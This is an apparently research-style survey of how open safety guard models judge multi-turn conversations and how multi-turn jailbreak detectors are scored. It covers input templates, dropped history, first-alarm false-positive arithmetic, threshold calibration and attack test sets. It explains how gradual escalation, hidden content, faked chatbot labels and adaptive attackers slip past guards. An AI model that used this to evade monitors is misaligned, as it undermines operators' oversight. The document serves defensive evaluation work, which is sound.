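*LLaVAShield* (2025), a paper on dialogues that mix text and images, describes flattening conversations in this way for OpenAI's moderation service, by joining the chatbot's messages from several turns into one string. For Llama Guard 4, the same researchers kept the dialogue's structure and called the model twice, first without the final reply to judge the user and then with it to judge the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues did not flatten conversations. They gave earlier turns only to Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, whose designs allow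 it, and had WildGuard judge each turn separately.

The templates and the make-up of the training data for ShieldGemma and WildGuard are documented. Neither developer reports testing its model on a pasted transcript, so the effect of one is inferred from the templates and training data.

The most basic problem is that the input no longer resembles the training data. Both guards were trained on single messages, not on seven-message scripts under the label "Human user:". The closest match in WildGuard's training set may be the long adversarial prompts that wrap a request in a story or a role-play. The guard could therefore flag an ordinary conversation, or it could miss a real escalation that resembles the thousands of harmless stories in the set. It is hard to predict which error would be more common.

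Other results suggest that WildGuard's accuracy depends a good deal on how closely the text resembles its training data. When Rao and colleagues trained it without the synthetic adversarial prompts, F1 on adversarial test prompts fell from 85.5% to 77.1%. Leaving out the prompts from real chat logs, about 2% of the training set, cut F1 on ToxicChat from 70.8% to 60.5%. Mozilla.ai reported that WildGuard's false positive rate was 1.2% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, and 78.9% on OR-Bench, which also tests for excessive caution. ShieldGemma's rates on the two tests were 10.8% and 13.7%. Rao and colleagues had modelled some of WildGuard's harmless training prompts on XSTest's categories. OR-Bench may contain more borderline prompts, but a gap as large as WildGuard's is a reason not to assume that its accuracy carries over to unfamiliar text.

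A mismatch with the template is not always serious. The OpenAI moderation set consists of web text that resembles neither a user's prompt nor a chatbot's reply. Google tested ShieldGemma on it by treating each text as a reply to an empty prompt, and the model got one of its better scores. But each text was a single passage with one author, so the guard didn't need to work out who had written which part.

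Pasting a whole transcript into the prompt field puts the chatbot's words where the guard expects only the user's. Suppose the chatbot in the door-lock dialogue had explained at length how locksmiths get past a lock. ShieldGemma's rule for prompts forbids text that contains harmful content as well as text that seeks it, so the guard could flag the user's prompt as harmful because of what the chatbot wrote. Labels such as "User" and "Assistant" inside the transcript might reduce the confusion, but they are ordinary text, and neither guard's documented format uses them to divide up a single field. A user could also type false labels into a message to fake a chatbot reply.

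The question put to the guard also stays the same. WildGuard's output still indicates whether "the human user's request" is harmful, and ShieldGemma's whether "the human question" breaks the rule. The pasted door-lock dialogue contains four user messages, so a "yes" might refer to any of them or to the overall direction, and the operator can't tell which. The ambiguity gets worse as the conversation grows. If a user makes one harmful request, the chatbot refuses, and the conversation moves on to cooking, every later call still includes the harmful request. A guard that flags any text containing that request would keep flagging the conversation even when the new messages are only about recipes.

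With either guard, a less distorting option would be to put the earlier conversation and the latest user message in the user field, and only the latest reply in the reply field. ShieldGemma's closing question would then still be about the right message, with the history as context. With WildGuard, the developer would use the answer about the reply, because the answer about the request would be as ambiguous as before. Another less distorting option would be to have a second language model rewrite the last message so that it makes sense alone, for instance as a question about opening the absent neighbour's lock. This keeps the input close to the training data, but the rewriting model then has the difficult task of working out what the message means in context, and any mistake it makes becomes part of the guard's input.

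### Software that accepts a list of messages

Some software for ShieldGemma takes a conversation as a list of messages, which may give the false impression that the guard uses all of them. Rocketknight1's *Add chat template* contributed code that turns such a list and one guideline into ShieldGemma's format. The demonstrations cover a lone user message and a user message with one reply. Ollama says that ShieldGemma judges the model's output if a "chat history" ends with a message from the assistant, but Ollama's example has only two messages.

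Neither page explains what happens to an eight-message list. The software might use only the last exchange, use only the first, or combine messages in some way. A developer can find out by printing the formatted text before sending it to the model, as Rocketknight1's demonstrations do. Without that check, a team could report that it tested ShieldGemma "with history" when the guard had received only one exchange.

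Even if the guard receives the whole conversation, the wording of its task may need to change. *TRACE* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, describes adapting Self-Reminder, a single-turn defence that adds safety reminders to the chatbot's own prompt. The adapted version explicitly tells the chatbot to assess the whole conversation and not only the latest turn. A developer could reword ShieldGemma's or WildGuard's question in the same way. The question would then match the transcript, but the guard would have been trained only on the old wording.

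## Newer open guards, and the software that passes them the conversation

Qwen3Guard can receive earlier turns without any rewording or pasting. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the instructions for the whole-text version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, include a marked block for the conversation. They then tell the guard to assess "ONLY THE LAST USER's query in the above conversation", or only the last assistant response when the guard checks a reply. Meta has used nearly the same wording since Llama Guard 2, with the same consequences for the door-lock dialogue.

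### Qwen3Guard's third label

Qwen3Guard has three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. A user's message is controversial if it contains nothing explicitly prohibited but its intent, context or likely answers leave room for misuse. The third door-lock message, which mentions the absent neighbour and the model of lock, seems to fit that description.

The operator of Qwen3Guard decides whether the "controversial" label counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, the 8B model's F1 for prompts is 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Aegis, a test set labelled under a stricter policy, it is 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. A Qwen3Guard result on conversations is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers report the mode.

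The "jailbreak" category is less useful for conversations than its name suggests. It covers attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, and nobody in the door-lock dialogue tries to do that. The guard would have to flag the request under "non-violent illegal acts", which includes advice on stealing.

The Qwen team trained the guard on more than 1.19 million examples, 41% of them prompts and 59% replies. Language models wrote many of the prompts, and several Qwen models voted on the labels. The team also trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, and labeled an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed on it.

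The team also wrote pairs of prompts with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat a verb like "make" as a warning sign. A guard for conversations would also benefit from pairs in which the same last message is safe after one history and unsafe after another. The report doesn't describe any such pairs or mention multi-turn training data, and it gives no separate result for multi-turn dialogues. The format can include history, but the developer has published no evidence that the model learned to use it.

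### Nemotron's template and a disputed claim about history

NVIDIA has moved in the other direction, from multi-turn input to a single exchange. The documentation for its earlier text-only guard, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, allows single or multiple turns, and the task line covers unsafe content in the conversation's user or agent messages. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the current model's input as one user message with an optional image, reply and custom policy. The guard rates the user's input and the reply separately in one call.

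The published template is more permissive than that description and accepts a list of messages as long as the user and the assistant alternate, so the door-lock dialogue would go through without an error. But the code inserts the full instructions, including the list of 24 harm categories and the marker that opens the conversation, before every user message. With four user messages, the guard receives four copies of the instructions and four opening markers, followed by a single closing marker.

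The requested output doesn't fit a long dialogue either. It has one line for the safety of "the user input", without indicating which of the four user messages that means. The guard is supposed to omit the line for the reply if there is no reply, but at the fourth user message the transcript already contains three earlier replies, and the guard could reasonably rate one of those. Putting a summary of earlier turns in a system message wouldn't avoid the problem, because the published code stores the system message in a variable and never prints it.

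Singh and colleagues built each training example from a prompt, with an optional image and an optional reply. The largest source was human-labelled images with text, followed by a multilingual text dataset with the same name as the older guard. That dataset may include some dialogues, but the paper doesn't mention any. The researchers tested the guard on images, text, languages, custom policies, false alarms and speed, but not on multi-turn dialogue. On ordinary text benchmarks, Nemotron's average F1 was 0.85 for prompts and 0.83 for replies, slightly below Qwen3Guard's 0.89 and 0.86.

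In their November 2026 evaluation, Zhang and colleagues withheld conversation history from most of the classifiers on the grounds that these were designed for single turns. The developers' own documents support a different division between single-turn and multi-turn classifiers.

| Guard | History in the documented input? | Did Zhang and colleagues supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | Yes, with a second run without it |
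| Qwen3Guard | Yes | No |
| Nemotron 3.5 | No, though the template accepts a longer list | Yes |
| WildGuard | No | No |

They were right about Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, but Qwen3Guard's template allows conversation history. "Designed for" could refer to training instead of format, but that wouldn't justify treating Qwen's and NVIDIA's guards differently, since neither company describes any multi-turn training data. The confusion may come from the older Nemotron guard, whose documentation did describe multi-turn input.

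The study's Qwen3Guard scores therefore measure how well the guard judges each turn alone, and they don't show how it performs with a transcript. Nemotron's scores are also hard to interpret. If the researchers used NVIDIA's template unchanged, the guard received the repeated instructions along with the history. They ran Llama Guard 3 with and without earlier turns but report no such comparison for Nemotron, so the study can't separate the effect of the history from the effect of the format.

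### Granite Guardian's short template

The prompt template for IBM's first Granite Guardian models had no field for earlier turns. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) gives a template with one user message, one assistant message and a definition of the risk. The opening line specifies which message to judge, and the guard answers "Yes" or "No". The training data also had a "context" field, which held retrieved documents rather than earlier turns and was used to check whether a chatbot's answer matched its sources.

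Like Meta and Google, IBM started from Anthropic's dialogues and cut them. Padhi and colleagues kept only the first user message of each dialogue and had three language models write new replies. People labelled 7,000 of the resulting pairs. This was a sensible way to get clean labels, since a person can judge one exchange quickly, but it removed the examples from which a guard could have learned to follow a conversation.

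The synthetic jailbreak data had a similar limit. IBM rewrote harmful requests using 24 strategies, one or three at a time, and collected prompts generated by automated attacks. The paper describes these as adversarial prompts, not escalating dialogues.

IBM's fuller technical report, *Granite Guardian* (2024), warns that operators must use the models only with the prescribed template, and that any deviation may produce unexpected or harmful outputs. Pasting a transcript into the user field would be such a deviation. IBM later added a conversation check, which gives operators a documented alternative. The paper on the first models does not describe the data behind that check.

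### Judging a reply while the chatbot writes it

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, gives a verdict on each token of a reply as the chatbot produces it. It works in four steps:

1. The application sends the user's message to the chatbot and the guard at the same time. The guard labels the message once it has processed the final token.
2. The application decides from that label whether to continue.
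3. The chatbot starts its reply, and the application forwards each new token to the guard. The guard returns a severity label and a category for that token.
4. If two tokens in a row are unsafe or controversial, the guard flags the reply from the second one on. The two-token rule prevents one stray label from stopping a harmless answer.

The guard doesn't write its verdict as a word. Small classifiers attached to the language model's last layer calculate the probabilities directly:

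severity = softmax(W₂ · LayerNorm(W₁ · h)).

Here h is the list of numbers the model computes at the current token, W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and LayerNorm rescales the values. The softmax function turns the result into three probabilities, for safe, controversial and unsafe. User messages and replies have separate weights. The model computes h from the current token and everything before it in the input, so earlier turns can affect the verdict on a new token only if they are in that input.

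Whether the guard receives the earlier turns depends on the application. The sample code on Qwen's model card sends everything up to the end of the last user message in one call. It then sends the reply token by token, with a stored state so that the guard doesn't have to process the earlier text again. For the door-lock dialogue, a developer who starts from the full transcript would send all seven messages in that first call. However, the sample conversation has only one user message and one reply, and the code starts with an empty state and closes it after the reply. A developer who opens a new stream for each turn and sends only the new message would give the guard "and for that model?" without the earlier messages about the neighbour.

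Even with the full transcript, a streaming guard has to classify a reply before it is complete. An opening such as "For that one, you would first" is harmless on its own, so the guard has to infer from the history where it may lead. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* warns that the streaming version may be less reliable on ambiguous or context-dependent phrases early in a reply. Follow-up answers in a gradually escalating conversation often consist of such phrases.

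The training labels also focused on the individual reply. To find where an unsafe reply became unsafe, the Qwen team cut it off after each token and had several language models continue it. A token qualified if Qwen3Guard-Gen labelled at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial and a larger Qwen model also judged the text up to that point to be unsafe. The first qualifying token and all later ones received the reply's label. The procedure does not identify the turn at which a conversation becomes unsafe.

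The method works well on single replies. In 813 test replies where people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the guard's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. Replies that included the chatbot's reasoning were harder, and the guard caught about 67% of them within the first 128 tokens. The streaming version scored around two points lower than Qwen3Guard-Gen on average across the standard benchmarks.

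Streaming also saves computation. Suppose an operator instead reruns a whole-text guard after every 32 tokens, sending the reply so far each time. A 320-token reply then requires

32 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1,760 reply tokens,

unless the server caches earlier work. The streaming guard processes each of the 320 tokens once.

An application can also have the chatbot retry an unsafe reply instead of just cutting it short. The Qwen team combined the guard with a method called CARE, which holds back 40 tokens, deletes unsafe text and has the chatbot try again up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful single prompts, the share of a small Qwen chatbot's replies that a larger Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. That is a large improvement for a modest delay, but the test contained no escalating dialogues.

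### When the calling software drops the history

A guard can use only the turns it receives, and the software between it and the application may not pass on every turn. For example, Llama Guard 3's own format accepts a full transcript, but Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page describes a wrapper that takes only one string for the user's message and, optionally, one for the reply. The wrapper is part of any-guardrail, Mozilla.ai's common interface for several guards. The page's parameter table suggests that the first input can also be a list, but according to the text on the same page, it can't.

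At the end of the door-lock dialogue, the wrapper can send Llama Guard two of the eight messages. If the application checks the user's last message before the chatbot answers, Llama Guard receives only "and for that model?" and will probably return "safe". The wrapper then reports the input as valid, and the result doesn't show that three turns are missing. The wrapper returns no score, so the developer can't compensate by lowering the threshold.

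The one indirect clue is the guard's input token count, which the result includes. With 200-token messages and the full history, the count should rise by about 400 with each turn, but under this wrapper it stays roughly level however long the conversation gets. Joining the transcript into one string would bring back the problems of pasted transcripts, but calling the model directly with Meta's template avoids them.

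Other software lets the developer choose how much of the conversation to send. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a guide called *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B* that shows how to send the guard a list of messages through a standard chat interface. The guide sets a limit of 32,768 tokens, enough for about 160 messages of 200 tokens before subtracting the instructions, but its example contains only one user message. The hosting company Baseten's example for Nemotron 3.5 also contains one user message, with a note on how to append the chatbot's reply. Neither example removes history, but a developer who copies one and substitutes the latest message will get a single-turn guard, as with LlamaIndex's standard function.

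The software that returns a guard's verdict can also change what that verdict means. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Qwen3Guard, described on its *qwen3 guard* page, fails a "controversial" message unless the developer turns strict mode off. If Qwen3Guard gave the message about the neighbour's lock that label, the strict mode setting would determine whether the conversation reached its fourth turn.

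## How a guard is scored on a whole dialogue: decision rules, test sets and labels

A guard that runs at every turn produces a series of verdicts, which a tester has to combine into one result for the dialogue. The usual rule is to stop at the first turn the guard flags. In the door-lock dialogue, the guard might pass the first two turns and flag the third, about the absent neighbour's lock. The conversation would then end before the fourth message.

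### Stopping at the first alarm

Zhang and colleagues apply the rule in two set-ups. The guard checks each turn either before the chatbot answers, or after the chatbot has written its reply but before the user sees it. In both set-ups, a single alarm ends the conversation. For a recorded dialogue, this is equivalent to comparing the highest turn score with the threshold.

The cost of the rule grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose the guard flags each turn of a harmless dialogue with probability f, independently of the other turns. It passes one turn with probability 1 − f and all n turns with probability (1 − f)^n, so it stops the dialogue with probability

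1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f at 2% and ten turns, the result is 18.3%. At 20 turns it is 33.2%, and the same figure applies to ten turns if the guard checks the user's message and the reply separately, each with a 2% error rate. An operator who wants to stop at most 5% of harmless ten-turn dialogues has to solve for f:

f = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/10) ≈ 0.51%.

That target is hard to meet. Meta reports a false positive rate of 4.0% for Llama Guard 3 on English replies, and at that rate the formula gives a false positive rate of 33.5% for a ten-turn dialogue.

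Real turns aren't independent, though. The messages in one conversation share a topic and vocabulary, so if a nurse's question about overdoses sets off the guard, the follow-up questions probably will too. A guard that receives the history also processes the same sentences again at every turn. False alarms therefore tend to cluster in certain dialogues, and the guard stops fewer dialogues than the formula predicts. Suppose the false alarm rate is 2% per turn and every dialogue has ten turns. If the guard flags every turn of some dialogues and nothing in the rest, it stops 2% of dialogues. If no two false alarms fall in the same dialogue, it stops 20%.

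A mixture is more realistic. Suppose the guard flags 0.5% of turns in nine tenths of the dialogues and 15.5% in the remaining tenth, which deal with sensitive subjects, so the average is still 2%. If turns are independent within each group, the guard stops about 12.5% of ten-turn dialogues overall, but 81% of the sensitive ones. The overall rate is below 18.3%, yet people like the nurse can hardly use the service. Single-message error rates don't show how false flags are distributed across dialogues, so a tester has to run the guard on whole harmless dialogues.

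Longer dialogues can also inflate recall. Under the first-alarm rule, an early alarm counts as a catch even if the guard wrongly flagged a harmless opening message. A guard that flagged 2% of turns at random would catch 18.3% of ten-turn attacks. Testing it on harmless dialogues of the same length would reveal the problem, because it would flag 18.3% of those too.

Some testers use a single verdict instead. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, describe a detector built at the security company Zscaler. They define a first-alarm rule for early warning but score the detector on one decision at the end of each conversation. False alarms can't accumulate across turns that way, but the verdict comes too late to block a harmful reply mid-conversation. A single final verdict also suits guards like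 Llama Guard badly, since they judge only the last message.

An operator could also require more than one flagged turn before flagging a conversation. Hu and colleagues tried something similar with a general Llama model, which classified each conversation from three angles: the user's intent, the possible harm and known jailbreak patterns. Flagging a conversation on any one positive answer caught 47.1% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. Requiring two positive answers lowered those figures to 37.0% and 3.2%. Requiring two flagged turns would presumably involve a similar trade-off, and it could miss attacks that succeed with a single harmful reply, which may be all the attacker wants.

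### Choosing the threshold for a dialogue

Zhang and colleagues report each guard at the threshold where it stops 5% of the harmless dialogues, so that guards with very different score scales can be compared fairly. With 200 harmless dialogues, a tester would rank each dialogue by its highest score and set the threshold just below the tenth-highest. However, the result depends on only a few dialogues. The study's test sets contain 86 to 208 harmless dialogues, so 5% is about four in the smallest set and ten in the largest. If a guard stops 4 of 86, the true rate at which it stops harmless dialogues could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

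Zhang and colleagues' method, Conf-Guard, uses known attacks to set the threshold instead. The operator chooses the share of attacks to stop, γ, and collects n known attacks. The method then finds the most lenient threshold at which the guard stops at least (n + 1)γ of them in time. With 416 known attacks and a target of 95%, the guard must stop at least 397 in time. A new attack then has at least a 95% chance of being stopped in time, provided it comes from the same source as the known ones.

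The guarantee does not limit how many harmless dialogues the guard stops. With only 15 known attacks, a 95% target would require the guard to catch 15.2 of them. That is impossible, so the method would have to end every conversation at the start. The guarantee also depends on the attacks staying the same. When the researchers set thresholds on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

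### Where the attacks come from

The main test set written by people is Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), from the data company Scale AI. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes its 537 attacks, which contain 2,912 user messages, or about 5.4 each. For most of the set, experienced red teamers had 30 minutes per attempt, and a human reviewer and GPT-4o checked the attempts they marked as successful. The target chatbots had extra safety training or similar defences but no guard model, so the attackers had no reason to make their messages look harmless to one. MHJ attacks could therefore be easier for guards to catch than attacks on a guarded service.

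MHJ also contains less gradual escalation than its name suggests. Li and colleagues labelled each attack with its main tactic, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts. Only 109 of the 537 attacks, about a fifth, rely mainly on a series of turns that seem harmless in isolation. Another 156 mainly hide the harmful content among symbols, synonyms or other text, and 146 are direct requests. About 8% of the successful attempts on HarmBench, the list of harmful tasks behind most of the set, needed only one turn. A guard could therefore do fairly well on MHJ by spotting single suspicious messages.

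Scale AI removed the chatbots' replies before publishing the set. Prompt classification can be tested without them, but testing response classification requires generating new ones, as Zhang and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user's messages stay the same, so they may not fit the new replies. If the original chatbot offered two options and the user wrote "the second one", that message makes no sense when the new chatbot has refused to offer any.

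SafeMTData is a static set of conversations written by language models. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack that produced it, ActorAttack, later renamed ActorBreaker. The attack starts from a person, book or organisation connected with a harmful subject and approaches the subject in up to five messages. The attacking model writes both sides of the conversation in advance, so the script doesn't depend on the real chatbot's replies. Adapting the script during the attack, which is optional, raised the average success rate on five chatbots from 72.7% to 81.2%. Fixed scripts are therefore a reasonable test, though somewhat easier for the defender than adapted ones.

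The name SafeMTData can refer to different sets of data. Ren and colleagues built 1,680 training dialogues from 600 harmful instructions, inserting a refusal at the point where the chatbot first gave a harmful reply. The *SafeMTData* page on Hugging Face lists about 2,280 rows, and the roughly 600 rows beyond those dialogues are presumably attack scripts. A guard that classifies replies should label the inserted refusals safe, but a guard that classifies prompts should often flag the messages that led to them.

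*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) generates attacks, so its dialogues differ from one chatbot to the next. One model plans the conversation, a second writes the messages and a third scores each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5. If the score falls, the system rewrites the message and tries again. The default limit is seven turns, and the attack succeeds if any reply scores 5.

Rahman and colleagues count success per harmful goal, and their system can try several plans for each. The arithmetic is the same as for the first-alarm rule, but here it favours the attacker, who needs only one attempt to succeed. If a guard lets through 10% of attack dialogues and the attacker makes ten independent attempts at the same goal, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A guard with 90% recall per dialogue could therefore let an attack through on 65% of goals.

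In saved X-Teaming dialogues, the attacker adapted only to the chatbot it was attacking. To test a guard against an adaptive attacker, the tester has to run the guard during the attack, so that the attacking model can respond when the guard blocks a message. The same limitation applies to the dialogues that Zhang and colleagues generated by having one model attack and another reply, using 13 strategies and ten topics. They scored fixed sets of dialogues at many thresholds, so the attacker couldn't change course after an alarm.

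*SafeDialBench* (2025) is a benchmark of multi-turn dialogues. Its developers generated the dialogues with several language models, then passed them to human annotators and expert reviewers. The benchmark grades how well a chatbot identifies a risk, handles it and stays consistent. These grades can't be used directly as labels for a guard, so a tester still has to decide which messages or dialogues the guard should flag. Hu and colleagues treat the set as a source of attacks.

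### Where the harmless dialogues come from

WildChat, a collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT, is a common source of harmless dialogues. Its advantage is that real people wrote the messages, with typos, abrupt changes of subject and odd requests. But some were trying to jailbreak ChatGPT. Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates and role-play safety tests in their sample of 2,000 conversations and kept them as part of normal traffic. Zhang and colleagues used only the WildChat conversations that counted as benign.

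The difference can matter a good deal at a 5% limit. If 3% of the dialogues labelled harmless contained jailbreak attempts, a guard that caught all of them could wrongly flag only another 2% before reaching the limit. The tester would have to raise the guard's threshold, and the guard would then miss more of the labelled attacks. Removing every doubtful conversation causes the opposite problem, because it also removes the harmless ones that are hardest to judge. Hu and colleagues deliberately include such hard cases by adding harmless dialogues that, like attacks, run long, get more complex or include polite follow-ups.

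### What counts as an attack, and when it begins

Test sets differ on whether an attack has to succeed to count. Some base the label on what the user wanted, so an attempt is enough, while others base it on whether the chatbot's reply shows that the attack succeeded. Variants of the door-lock dialogue show where the two kinds of label differ.

| What happens | Label by attempt | Label by success |
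|---|---|---|
| The user asks how to get into the neighbour's house, and the chatbot explains | Attack | Attack |
| The user asks the same question, and the chatbot refuses | Attack | Harmless |
| The user drops the subject after the third turn | Unclear | Harmless |
| The neighbour asked the user to feed the cat, the key snapped, and the chatbot explains how to open the lock | Harmless | Depends on whether the policy forbids the instructions themselves |

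In the second row, flagging the user's question is correct under one scheme and a false positive under the other. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that datasets disagree on this point and follow each dataset's own definition, so their overall score mixes the two schemes. They count SafeMTData among their safe conversations and describe the users' intentions as benign. But Ren and colleagues built those training dialogues from harmful instructions and describe no harmless users, so a guard that flagged the attack would lose points.

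Success labels are a particular problem for a guard that acts before the chatbot replies. In the training data of Hu and colleagues, a conversation is a jailbreak if any of the chatbot's messages contains harmful content obtained through manipulation. But they remove the chatbot's final message before running the detector. Two dialogues could be identical up to that message, with a harmful answer in one and a refusal in the other. The detector would receive the same text for both, so it would misclassify one of them.

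Including failed attacks in a test set can distort a detector's score. Sheta and colleagues ran Crescendo, the escalation attack, on 200 harmful goals, and 149 of the attacks succeeded. The other 51 crashed because the attacking model's input grew too long, and the researchers stored only the original request for each, as a single blunt message. Including those 51 raised one detector's AUC from 0.50 to 0.59. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless dialogue, so 0.50 is no better than chance. Sheta and colleagues sensibly base their conclusions on the 149 successes. Treating all 200 as Crescendo attacks would have made the detector look better than it was.

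Evaluators must also choose what marks the start of an attack. Zhang and colleagues use either the user's first malicious message or the first harmful reply. In the door-lock dialogue, an annotator might mark the third message as the first malicious one, while the first harmful reply comes in the fourth turn. A guard that flags the dialogue in the fourth turn, before the user sees the reply, is in time by the reply label but a turn late by the message label. On the MHJ attacks, WildGuard failed to stop 34.9% in time by the reply label and 69.8% by the message label. The labels don't account for the whole gap, because WildGuard also received the reply in the first test but only the user's message in the second.

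Even careful turn-by-turn labels leave some doubt about where an attack starts. Three people checked the machine's labels for a tenth of the attack dialogues in half of the study's datasets, and agreed with them 95.5% of the time on average. Agreement tends to be higher when people check existing labels, as they did here, than when they label from scratch. If 4.5% of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, about 21% of five-turn dialogues contain at least one wrong label.

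A guard's score also depends on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o, which agreed with HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time and with Llama Guard 3 only 69.1% of the time. Llama Guard 3 would therefore lose points on a test set labelled by GPT-4o for many verdicts that reflect a different standard of harm.

### Compliant chatbots and different ways of counting

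Because a cautious chatbot can hide a guard's misses, Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks against both a normal chatbot and one told to put compliance ahead of safety. On the Gemini dialogues, switching to the compliant chatbot roughly doubled the attack success rate for the small Llama Guard 3 without history but nearly halved it for WildGuard. The drop may be because a compliant chatbot writes more openly harmful replies, which some guards catch easily. The compliant chatbot therefore changes what the guard has to judge as well as how often a miss does harm.

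Counting by message instead of by dialogue can change a guard's score even when its verdicts stay the same. Suppose a test has 50 attack dialogues with four user messages each, and the guard flags only the last message in 30 of them. Its recall per dialogue is 60%. If the tester labels all 200 user messages as unsafe because they belong to attacks, recall per message is 15%. If the tester labels only the 50 final messages as unsafe, recall per message is also 60%.

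False positives vary in the same way. A guard with a false positive rate of 2% per turn can stop anywhere from 2% to 20% of harmless ten-turn dialogues. Message-level scores also include messages that come after the first alarm, which wouldn't exist in a real deployment because the guard would have ended the conversation.

Papers count turns differently. Hu and colleagues count each message as a turn, so their average conversation of 9.3 turns has between four and five exchanges. Rahman and colleagues report an average of 5.08 turns for SafeMTData's training dialogues. Those turns may well be full exchanges, which would make the dialogues slightly longer than Hu and colleagues' conversations rather than about half as long.

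### A threshold that did not transfer

The study by Sheta and colleagues shows how much can depend on the harmless dialogues. They tested GradSafe, a detector that adds the beginning of a compliant answer ("Sure") to the user's text. It then computes the gradient, meaning the direction in which the chatbot's weights would change to make that answer more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between this direction and the one that known harmful prompts typically produce. Sheta and colleagues scored every run of up to three consecutive user messages and kept the highest score, which is a form of the first-alarm rule.

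They first compared the MHJ attacks with 183 harmless dialogues that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about cooking, travel, hobbies and similar subjects. The detector's AUC was 0.98, and at the threshold with the best F1 it flagged 16 of the harmless dialogues (8.74%). They then applied the same threshold to 2,000 WildChat conversations matched to the attacks in length. The detector flagged 1,817 of them (90.85%), and its AUC fell to 0.76.

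The content of the real conversations, rather than their length, has to account for most of this difference. The synthetic dialogues were mostly two turns long, so some increase was likely on longer ones. But 740 of the WildChat conversations had only two or three user messages. Even if the detector flagged all 1,260 longer conversations, it must also have flagged at least 557 (75%) of the short ones. The failure also appeared when the researchers joined all the user's messages and scored them once, so repeated checks couldn't have raised the rate. At the threshold for this method, the detector flagged 15.3% of the synthetic dialogues and 90.65% of the real ones.

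Choosing the threshold by F1 probably made things worse. Attacks made up three quarters of the synthetic comparison, so flagging every dialogue would already give an F1 of 85%, and false alarms had little effect on the choice. With the WildChat conversations, flagging everything gives an F1 of only 35%. A stricter threshold would have stopped fewer harmless conversations, but the drop in AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, shows that the detector also became worse at telling attacks from harmless dialogues.

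The 90.85% figure is weak evidence of how often an open guard would stop real conversations. GradSafe compares gradients with one fixed direction, while a guard model has learned from thousands of labelled texts and applies a written or learned policy. GradSafe's results also depended heavily on the chatbot, and its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.59 with a Qwen model in place of Llama. Sheta and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 only on the user's messages and didn't test whether its threshold would transfer.

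Other evidence suggests that classifiers that judge text have a milder version of the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the instructions for Llama Guard 3 and used its verdicts directly, with no threshold to adjust. It stopped none of the 208 harmless dialogues in any of the generated test sets, but between 12.8% and 14.0% of the WildChat ones. GPT-4.1 isn't an open guard, and the WildChat sets had fewer than 90 harmless dialogues each, but only the dialogues changed between tests, not the classifier. WildGuard's false positive rates also differed widely between two sets of harmless single prompts, at 1.2% and 78.9%.

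A guard's false positive rate on dialogues is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless set. The 5% comparison that Zhang and colleagues use is fair between guards, but it picks each guard's threshold on the same harmless dialogues used for the reported results. It therefore skips the step that went wrong for GradSafe, which is setting the threshold in advance. An operator has to do this, ideally on harmless conversations from their own service, and then check the threshold on separate ones. To measure a rate of 5% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, an operator needs about 1,800 harmless dialogues, roughly nine times as many as the largest test set in that study contains.

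## Detection of single-turn and multi-turn attacks compared

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) directly compared guards' performance on seven single-turn attacks and two multi-turn ones. When WildGuard filtered users' messages, it let through at most 6% of each of five familiar kinds of single-turn attack, but 50% and 79.7% of the other two. It let through 75.7% of one multi-turn attack and 98% of the other. Because some single-turn attacks also got past WildGuard often, these results don't establish that spreading an attack over several turns is what defeats the guard.

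### Guards that judge the user's messages

"SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of security paper that surveys a field. In their survey, Wang and colleagues also tested nine defences on two older open chatbots, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. The defences include the first Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers tested each of these three on both the user's message and the chatbot's reply.

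Three of the attacks are fixed sets of text: 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, 315 harmful Bengali prompts from the MultiJail dataset, and 600 ActorAttack scripts from SafeMTData. The other six start from the same 100 harmful instructions. GCG appends an optimised string of characters, AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak text, and DrAttack splits the request into fragments within one message. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming are adaptive, so the guard receives different text in each run. Of these six, only X-Teaming uses several turns.

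For guards that check prompts, the pass rate is the share of attacks that get past the guard. An attack counts as successful if it gets past the guard and GPT-4o gives the chatbot's output the top harmfulness score, 5 out of 5. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they combined a guard's verdicts on several turns into one pass rate for a dialogue. The table shows their results with Llama 3 as the chatbot.

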